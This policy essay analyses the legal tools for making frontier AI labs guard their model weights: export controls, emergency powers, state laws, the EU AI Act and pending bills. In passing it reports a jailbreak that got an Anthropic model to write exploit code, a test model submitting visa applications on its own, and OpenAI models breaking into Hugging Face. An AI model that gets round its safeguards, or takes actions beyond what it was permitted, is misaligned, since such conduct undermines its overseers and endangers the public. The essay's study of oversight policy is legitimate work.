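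A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees this work under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

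One of the task force's projects could help directly against theft. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2023 forum breach would presumably have qualified. However, there is no stated penalty for a lab that keeps such a breach quiet.

### Is a voluntary review a licence in practice?

A licensing requirement makes it illegal to release a model without permission. The Next Web argues that the federal review has a similar effect, because secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview create "a de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. VandeHei's reporting that models were delayed and rejected supports this argument.

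The pressure to take part can also be public. According to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), the White House called on Meta in June to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. The call came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic.

Defenders of the system can answer that it is not a real licence, because the order attaches no penalty to refusal. A developer can skip the review and release its model the same day without breaking any rule in the order. The Congressional Research Service lists the possibility that major developers will decline as one of the order's weaknesses, and a real licence would not let them decline. When Meta did not take part, the White House responded publicly by asking it to join.

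The defenders are right about the law, but a lab that sells to the Pentagon or employs many foreign researchers could lose a lot by refusing a review. The best evidence that labs are free to refuse would be a leading lab releasing a covered model without a review and the government not penalising it. Outsiders might not recognise such a case, because they may not know which models the NSA has designated.

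Informal pressure is also a poor substitute for a licence if the aim is to protect weights. A licence could require a security level such as SL3, and an inspector could check it. If an agency only delays a release, the lab can afterwards go back to guarding its weights as it did before. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. To protect weights, it would need to include a security standard.

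### When test results have changed security

Cryptography is the clearest case of a model's abilities leading to tighter security. The labs' discoveries in that field led them to tighten security around their most capable models and led the NSA to draft rules on clearances. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security to a model's abilities in their own policies. The executive order required none of these measures, which came from company decisions and NSA requests.

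CAISI's evaluations have no comparable public result. CAISI may have privately advised labs on protecting weights, but NIST's announcement describes evaluations of models, not inspections of labs. The June order to Anthropic set no standard for protecting weights either.

The government could use the NSA's designations to connect the two subjects with little extra work. The covered frontier models are also the ones that would be the most dangerous hacking tools if stolen. The government could require a set level of protection for each model from the day it is designated, but this order does not provide the legal authority to make that binding on every lab.

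Such a rule would still miss some models worth stealing. The benchmark measures cyber ability, so a model excellent at AI research but only moderately good at hacking could fall below the threshold, even though a thief could use it to build a stronger successor. The two abilities have tended to improve together, which narrows this gap. Timing is a bigger problem, because under the present framework the NSA may not see a model until the lab is nearly ready to release it.

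## Legal powers to order security without a new statute

A lab can decline a federal review under Executive Order 14409, but several older laws let the government issue binding orders even to companies that sell it nothing. Nobody wrote these laws with AI models in mind, and few could require a lab to strengthen its own security.

| Power | When officials can use it | What they can order | Could it make a lab harden its systems? |
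|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A company wants to send controlled technology abroad or release it to a foreign national | A licence, with conditions | Yes, as a condition of the licence |
| Defense Production Act | The President judges it necessary for national defence | Priority for defence orders; reports; inspections | Doubtful, but a lab could have to disclose its security measures |
| Emergency economic powers | The President declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | A ban on dealings that involve foreigners | Hardly |
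| Technology supply-chain rules | A product or supplier could let an adversary in | A ban on the product or supplier | Only by removing suspect equipment |
| Invention secrecy | Someone applies for a patent | Secrecy for the invention | No |
| Classification | The government owns, produces or controls the information | Clearances and secure storage | Only where the lab holds such information |
| Nuclear secrecy | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Secrecy, whoever produced the information | Possibly, for a model that holds nuclear secrets |

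The government has used export controls most forcefully, in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

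Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously told it of a national security threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

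At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell individual companies that they need an export licence for a named item. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Commerce had often sent these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

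HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the terms:

- Anthropic needed a licence before sending either model out of the United States, or moving it between or within foreign countries.
- It also needed one before releasing either model to a foreign national inside the United States, including its own employees.
- Violations would bring prompt criminal and civil penalties.
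- The requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. Its other models stayed available. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order.

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

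Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, and that the letter sets no criteria and provides for no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented a company that sued over the order, so it is not a neutral observer.

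The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The Commerce Department has not published the evidence behind its order.

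### Speed without a security standard

The June order shows that the government can impose a binding restriction on a lab within a day, without approval from Congress or a court. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get, according to S&P Global (2026). He said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary process. But if Reuters' source is right, Anthropic had taken part in government testing, and the approval it received kept Fable 5 free of restrictions for only three days.

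The order did not make the weights harder to steal. Foreign hackers faced the same defences on 13 June as on 11 June, and any spy with American citizenship would have kept their access. Rozenshtein noted that the order could also bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

The settlement came closer to a security requirement. Anthropic's promise to "detect and address security risks" could cover theft, and Lutnick could bring back the controls if the company broke that promise. However, the detailed commitments Anthropic published concern jailbreaks, early government access to models, shared threat intelligence and joint research. They include work on a voluntary, industry-wide security standard.

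An order this blunt also has serious drawbacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and argues that dependence on American models is now a demonstrated risk to those countries' cyber defence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for the government to have an option between those extremes. Licence conditions could provide one by requiring better security while the model stayed in use.

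### Is answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is in the export regulations and allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

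Each has a weakness. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians. The provision on emerging technologies applies to technologies identified through an interagency process, and the statute calls for public comment in that process. A challenger could argue that Commerce had skipped a required step. The department could reply that it had listed AI as a candidate technology in 2018.

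Both provisions also apply only to an export, re-export or transfer. Some releases of technology inside the United States legally count as exports to the recipient's home country, and are known as deemed exports. Whether using an AI model counts as an export depends on what the user receives.

| What happens | Case for calling it an export | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign researcher at the lab opens the weights | The weights are the technology itself | Weak, unless the weights are already public |
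| A foreign customer sends a prompt | The customer could use the answers to distil the model | The customer never receives the weights, architecture or code |
| The model writes attack code for a foreign user | The answer may be information needed to develop or use a controlled item | The June letter controlled whole models, not particular answers |

The critics have the better argument about ordinary prompts. The department's export bureau concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology does not count as its release. It also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can recover some source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United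 States is not a deemed export under the rules.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology. On this view, officials who fear that a jailbreak could give foreigners a powerful hacking tool may reasonably stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly in an emergency, but it doesn't establish that sending an answer to a customer is an export.

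No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a future challenger would have to bring a constitutional claim or show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

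### Turning a licence into a security requirement

The legal doubts mostly concern customers, who never touch the weights. The government is on firmer ground with the people who could steal them, because giving a foreign employee the file is much more like an ordinary release of technology. Commerce could use this to impose security in four steps:

1. It tells each frontier lab that it needs a licence before any foreign national gets access to the weights of its best models.
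2. The lab applies for licences for its foreign researchers.
3. Commerce grants them on conditions, such as two-person approval for handling weights or a cap on data leaving the building.
4. If the lab breaks a condition, it breaks export law. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Export controls are the best route to a security mandate under existing law. Commerce already attaches conditions to licences for foreign engineers in fields such as semiconductors, and it could use the same method for AI. It could also publish a general control on AI models with certain abilities, using a holding category for items that have no permanent entry on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests this step because it would show all developers where the threshold lies.

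A lab could avoid the conditions by giving access to the weights only to citizens and permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. That would be easy if few people handle the weights. Algorithmic secrets would be harder to restrict, because most researchers need to know some of them. If Commerce classed unpublished training methods as controlled technology, a lab could hardly employ a researcher on a temporary visa without a licence.

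The same rule would therefore cause serious staffing problems, though milder ones than a clearance requirement would. If half of the 500 non-citizens in the earlier clearance example were permanent residents, an export rule would require licences for the other 250, whereas a clearance requirement would exclude all 500. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could make it very difficult for American labs to hire foreign talent over the long term. Law firms, including Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), have also advised companies that use the models to consider checking their users' nationality.

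The Biden administration briefly placed the weights of advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The government still has the power to issue a similar rule, but officials would have to explain why they now wanted one.

### What the Defense Production Act could reach

Officials in *AI 2027* plan to use the Defense Production Act to move computing power to the leading lab. The act is better suited to that than to imposing security. IFP (2025) describes Title I of the act as a power to prioritise contracts, which lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

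Those words are the government's best argument for using the act to require security. The Pentagon might order access to a model and specify that the lab must guard the weights at SL4. But the regulations let a company refuse an order for a service it does not supply, and a lab that has never offered a model at SL4 could argue that it does not supply that service. A court might also doubt that a power to speed up supplies lets officials order changes to the supplier's facilities.

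During the dispute over military use of Claude, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic. *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* reports that Rozenshtein told Politico the government's approach could be the first step towards partial nationalisation of the AI industry. The threat was unrelated to theft, but it suggests that officials see the act as a way to override a lab's refusal.

The Defense Production Act is more useful for finding out how well labs are protected, because another part of it lets the government demand reports and records and inspect a company's premises when needed to administer the act. In January 2024, the Biden administration prepared to use the act to make developers report their safety test results (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The executive order behind this plan also required developers to report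 the physical and cyber defences around their model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A president could issue a similar demand again. A lab with poor security would have to disclose it, but the demand would not require the lab to improve. The most likely challenge is that requiring routine reports on commercial products goes beyond what the act needs. Most of the act is also temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran through September 2025, so any later use depends on extensions.

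### Emergency and supply-chain powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Chinese theft of frontier models would probably qualify.

The president could use IEEPA to stop a lab from serving a Chinese company or accepting its money. It would be hard to use the law to dictate how an American company secures its server room, though government lawyers might cite a lab's foreign shareholders as grounds. IEEPA also exempts the exchange of "informational materials" across borders. According to the Harvard essay, this exemption arguably covers a model and its outputs, which would give a lab a defence that ordinary export law lacks.

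Two other sets of rules deal with suppliers:

- Under Executive Order 13873, from 2019, Commerce can block technology linked to a foreign adversary. It could make a lab stop using Chinese networking equipment, a genuine but small improvement in security. The order mainly targets what comes into the country, so it would be an awkward basis for controlling a model that an American company built and runs.
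- Procurement laws let agencies exclude a supplier that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. They can shut a lab out of federal business but cannot tell it how to guard its own weights.

The Pentagon made two supply-chain designations of Anthropic. The one based on section 3252 of the defence code failed in a California court, as Parloff describes in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The appeals court upheld the other, which was based on a different rule, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A company's chances in court may therefore depend on which statute the government chooses.

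### Three kinds of secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention when a defence agency believes that publication would harm national security. Breaking the order can bring two years in prison. But the process depends on a patent application, which a lab that wants to keep a training method secret has little reason to file. The order also sets no standard for protecting the invention from theft.

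The government has used the act to restrict cryptography, the field in which the NSA asked the labs to pause in 2026. In 1978 it imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after a public outcry. A lab that received a secrecy order today could ask for compensation or bring a free-speech claim, but it could avoid an order by not applying for a patent.

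The government can rarely classify a lab's training method. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, applies only to government information, and a method does not become government information just because it is valuable or dangerous. An official must also expect that disclosing it would damage national security.

Nuclear information is the exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapon design and the production of nuclear material from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to get a temporary injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule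 is constitutional.

An AI model could fall under the act if it could produce a workable weapon design. The government might then argue that the model's weights contain restricted data and that only cleared people may handle them. A lab would answer that a file of numbers is not a weapon design, and that the model learned from public sources. Even if the government won, its power to order particular protections would be less clear than it is for data that people receive through activities authorised under the act, such as weapons contracts. The act would also not help secure a model whose main danger is hacking or automated research.

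### Constitutional objections

A lab could argue that weights are speech, and courts have accepted a similar argument about computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules restrained speech before publication, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

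People can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The free-speech argument is strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights. It is weak against a rule to prevent theft, because a closed lab loses no chance to speak when it is told to guard its weights better. Secrecy orders on training methods would raise a more serious free-speech problem, since researchers often want to publish their methods.

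An order that punishes a company for its opinions is also open to challenge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June controls and linked them to his earlier decision to cut off Anthropic. A lawyer could have offered this as evidence of retaliation. The lack of a hearing might also support a due-process claim. Outside court, Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

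If no statute fits, the President might claim the power to act anyway to protect the country. The main precedent is against him. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he defies its will.

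The President would be in a fairly strong position under this test if he set licence conditions on access to weights, because Congress gave him the power to control exports. His power to control ordinary prompts is more doubtful. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that members thought existing law did not cover remote use, though one chamber's vote does not settle what that law means. The President would be in a weaker position still if he ordered government officers to be placed in a private lab, since none of the laws in the table clearly authorises it.

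These limits only bind the government if somebody goes to court. Anthropic sued the Pentagon over the supply-chain designations, but it obeyed the June order and negotiated, and a customer sued over that order instead. Negotiation restored Anthropic's models in 18 days, which a court case might not have done. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), by September Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic" and explaining that the company had done what officials asked.

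### The case for presidential action

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argued that the security of frontier labs is a national security responsibility that Washington should not leave to companies as a business decision. It addressed its eight measures to the President, not Congress. Feldman was a law student who had built AI tools for federal agencies and had arranged to spend a summer on OpenAI's legal policy team, according to his Just Security author page, *Tal Feldman*.

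Their central claim is well supported, because a stolen model could harm people who never did business with the lab. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino had also urged the White House in May to secure models against adversaries, automate cyber defence and share more information with companies.

A president acting without a new statute would have to work around gaps in the law. The most plausible way would be to require reports under the Defense Production Act and also attach security conditions to export licences.

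## State laws, federal bills and other rules on protecting weights

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires every frontier lab to protect its weights to a government-set level. California requires large labs to publish a security plan and follow it, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately, including American labs that sell there. The common claim that no binding mandate exists is therefore true of US federal law and nearly true of state law, but the EU does have one.

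| Law | In force | What a lab must do about weights | Who sets the level of protection | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish its security practices and follow them | The lab | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | The lab | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 2027 | Much the same, with an outside audit | The lab | $3 million for a later violation |
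| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | The lab, subject to the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### State laws that hold a lab to its own plan

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer uses cybersecurity to stop people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission.

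The words "comply with" make a lab's published security promises legally binding. If a lab promises that two people must approve any access to its weights and then allows access with only one approval, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so how demanding the legal duty is depends on whether a lab promises to withstand foreign intelligence services or only to stop amateur hackers.

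A lab can also lower its own standard without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes and explains any major change to its framework within 30 days. In May 2025, before the law existed, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. Under the law, it could have done the same by publishing the change with a justification. Vague wording in a framework would also make a breach hard to prove.

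The penalty is small for a frontier lab. A company earning $35 billion a year, as OpenBrain does in 2026, takes in $1 million about every 15 minutes. But a lab could be penalized more than once for multiple violations, and a public finding that it had broken its word might cost it more in lost customers than the fine.

The reporting rules are even weaker on theft. In California, a lab has to report unauthorised access to its weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, finds that the New York and Illinois laws also define reportable incidents by actual harm. China's theft of Agent-2 in the scenario injures nobody at first, so OpenBrain could probably keep it secret from all three states without breaking these reporting rules. Labs have 15 days to report a qualifying incident in California and 72 hours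 in New York and Illinois.

Illinois adds an audit by an independent third party. FPF, which studied the bill shortly before the governor signed it on 6 July, found that its framework rules closely matched California's. If FPF is right, an auditor would check whether the lab follows its own plan, not whether the plan would stop a capable thief. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, makes the act sound more like a direct security mandate, describing it as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The audits may start later than the rest of the act. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the disclosure duties and treats the framework and audit duties separately.

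None of the three laws sets rules for algorithmic secrets. They may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, and several bills in Congress would override them.

### Europe's duty to provide adequate protection

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An explanatory passage in the act mentions model theft and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The passage goes further than the state laws in covering algorithmic secrets.

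The European Commission can fine a company that fails to meet this security mandate. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.05 billion for a company with OpenBrain's revenue, about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. An American lab that offers its model in Europe must meet the mandate even if it keeps the weights in the United States, so the most direct legal requirement on American labs to protect their weights comes from the EU.

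The word "adequate" is vague, but the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes it more specific. A lab that signs the Code sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to withstand, which must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. It also agrees to measures such as encrypting weights, limiting who can access them, and running background checks on people who could. It must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

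Signing the Code is optional. Meta refused, but it still has to meet Article 55 in some other way. The Code does not require labs to withstand attacks by the most capable states, so a lab well below SL5 could comply. The Commission could not issue fines until August 2026, so there has been little time to test what "adequate" means. It would also depend heavily on a company's own documents to judge an American data centre.

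The act also applies to models that a company places on the European market. A lab that kept its best model for its own research might argue that the duty did not cover that model. In AI 2027, China steals this kind of model from OpenBrain.

### The export rule of January 2025

The United States came close to a federal rule on weights in the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The rule also set security conditions for some of the foreign data centres that would hold advanced American AI technology.

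Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The licence requirement would have limited where copies of the weights could go, but a lab that kept its weights in one American building would have had no new duty to protect it.

### What the bills in Congress would require

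Five proposals show how far members of Congress have been willing to go. The last column covers only the protection of weights.

| Proposal | Latest known step | What it would do for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | House bill in June 2025, later a Senate version | Have the NSA write security guidance |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Make labs publish and follow a plan, with independent checks |
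| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | The same, plus federal minimum requirements and a duty to report theft |
| Senate framework | Draft under negotiation, September 2026 | Possibly cover weights through a general duty of care |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Nothing specific; the NSA would examine models before release |

The first proposal, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, is the mildest because AI labs would not have to follow the guidance it calls for. Four senior members of House committees on intelligence and China introduced it on 12 June 2025 (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a companion bill that would have the NSA write and share the guidance (Sen. Mark Kelly's office, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation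 to Protect American AI Innovation*). SC Media reported that this "playbook" would cover weight theft, insider threats and spying, and that the NSA would consult major developers and national laboratories. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as a separate law by early December 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would turn most of California's approach into federal law. Large developers would publish a framework that covered the security of their weights, and every six months a licensed outside organisation would check whether the developers followed it and whether it was good enough. CAISI would run the system for these organisations, according to LawAI. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would separately audit the measures protecting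 model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

In exchange, the draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. FPF expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. As drafted, the trade looks favourable for weight security, because none of those laws requires an outsider to judge whether the lab's plan is good enough. But Congress could weaken the federal duties during negotiations and leave the block on state laws in place.

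### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Obernolte took the frontier-model section out of the draft and introduced it as a separate bill in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closer to a security mandate than any other bill in the table.

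A developer would fall under the main rules if it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For such a developer, the bill would work like this:

1. Within 180 days of the law's passage, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security sets minimum requirements for frameworks. These have to address "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".
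2. Within a year of the law's passage, the developer publishes a framework and has to follow it.
3. Every year, an outside auditor with no financial stake in the company checks whether it did.
4. If the developer learns of unauthorised access to its weights, it has 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, whether or not anyone was hurt.
5. A violation can cost up to $1 million for each day it continues. A lab that ignored a requirement for 90 days could owe $90 million.

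How strong the law would be depends on the minimum requirements set in the first step. The bill's text allows the under secretary to require that every framework promise protection at SL3 or SL4, which would make the bill a security mandate. It also allows the under secretary to require only that each framework have a section on cybersecurity, in which case the bill would add little to California's law except audits, faster reporting and bigger fines.

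At least every six months, a licensed organisation would also judge whether developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years had adequate safeguards against catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an autonomous attack or crime, or a model escaping control. Weak weight security would count against a developer if a thief might use the model to build a biological weapon, but the assessor might have no grounds for objecting if the main danger were that China would use it to speed up AI research.

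The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could make the suspension depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" were in place, and so could tell a lab to stop using a model until it had capped its outgoing data. The June order to Anthropic set no such condition. An order under the bill would also have to state what would end it, and the June letter did not.

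The reporting section would have required OpenBrain to notify the Commerce Department of Agent-2's theft within three days. It would not have covered the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum, which did not involve weights.

In August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in it on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law by early December.

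### Reviewing models or securing them

The autumn proposals were tougher on dangerous models but had less to do with theft. On 18 September, Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to Mills, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release so it could test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer had complained in June that Executive Order 14409 "lacks real teeth" because it was voluntary (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

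Under a mandatory review, labs could no longer refuse testing, but, as with the voluntary review, they would not have to secure their weights. Adding a security inspection to the same bill would be a fairly small change, since the NSA knows more than any other agency about how foreign services break into networks.

Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care might cover a lab that protected its weights poorly, but a court would probably have to decide what counted as reasonable protection, perhaps only after a theft had caused harm.

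On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter asking senators to have the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards and to leave states free to go further. Such standards would address the main weakness of the state laws, but the letter concerns dangerous models in general and does not ask for a standard on weights.

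*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a system closer to what the scenarios describe. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels and require safeguards for each, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Dedicated examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. They would check the companies' safeguards but, unlike the officers who join OpenBrain's security team, would not run the defences.

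### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The election did not change any existing rule on weights. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

The bills in the table expire with the old Congress in early January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Gottheimer and Trahan's party will then control the committees, which should help, and the FRONTIER Act already has Republican backing. But any bill needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

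Democratic control could also make it harder to pass a law that overrides state laws, at least without stronger federal rules in return. The present state laws let each lab choose how well to protect its weights, so keeping them is useful mainly as a minimum standard if the federal law is weak.

### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues rated four ways to improve lab security. They scored how well each approach *minimised* the burden on industry, but the table gives the burden itself, so "high" means that companies would bear heavy costs. The last column adds the closest rules as of December 2026.

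| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden | Closest existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High | EU AI Act; the FRONTIER Act, if its minimum requirements were strict |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | FedRAMP; section 1513 of the 2026 defence act |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | None in full; the auditors in the September 2026 White House accord come closest |
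| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | CAISI testing; Executive Order 14409; the proposed NSA playbook |

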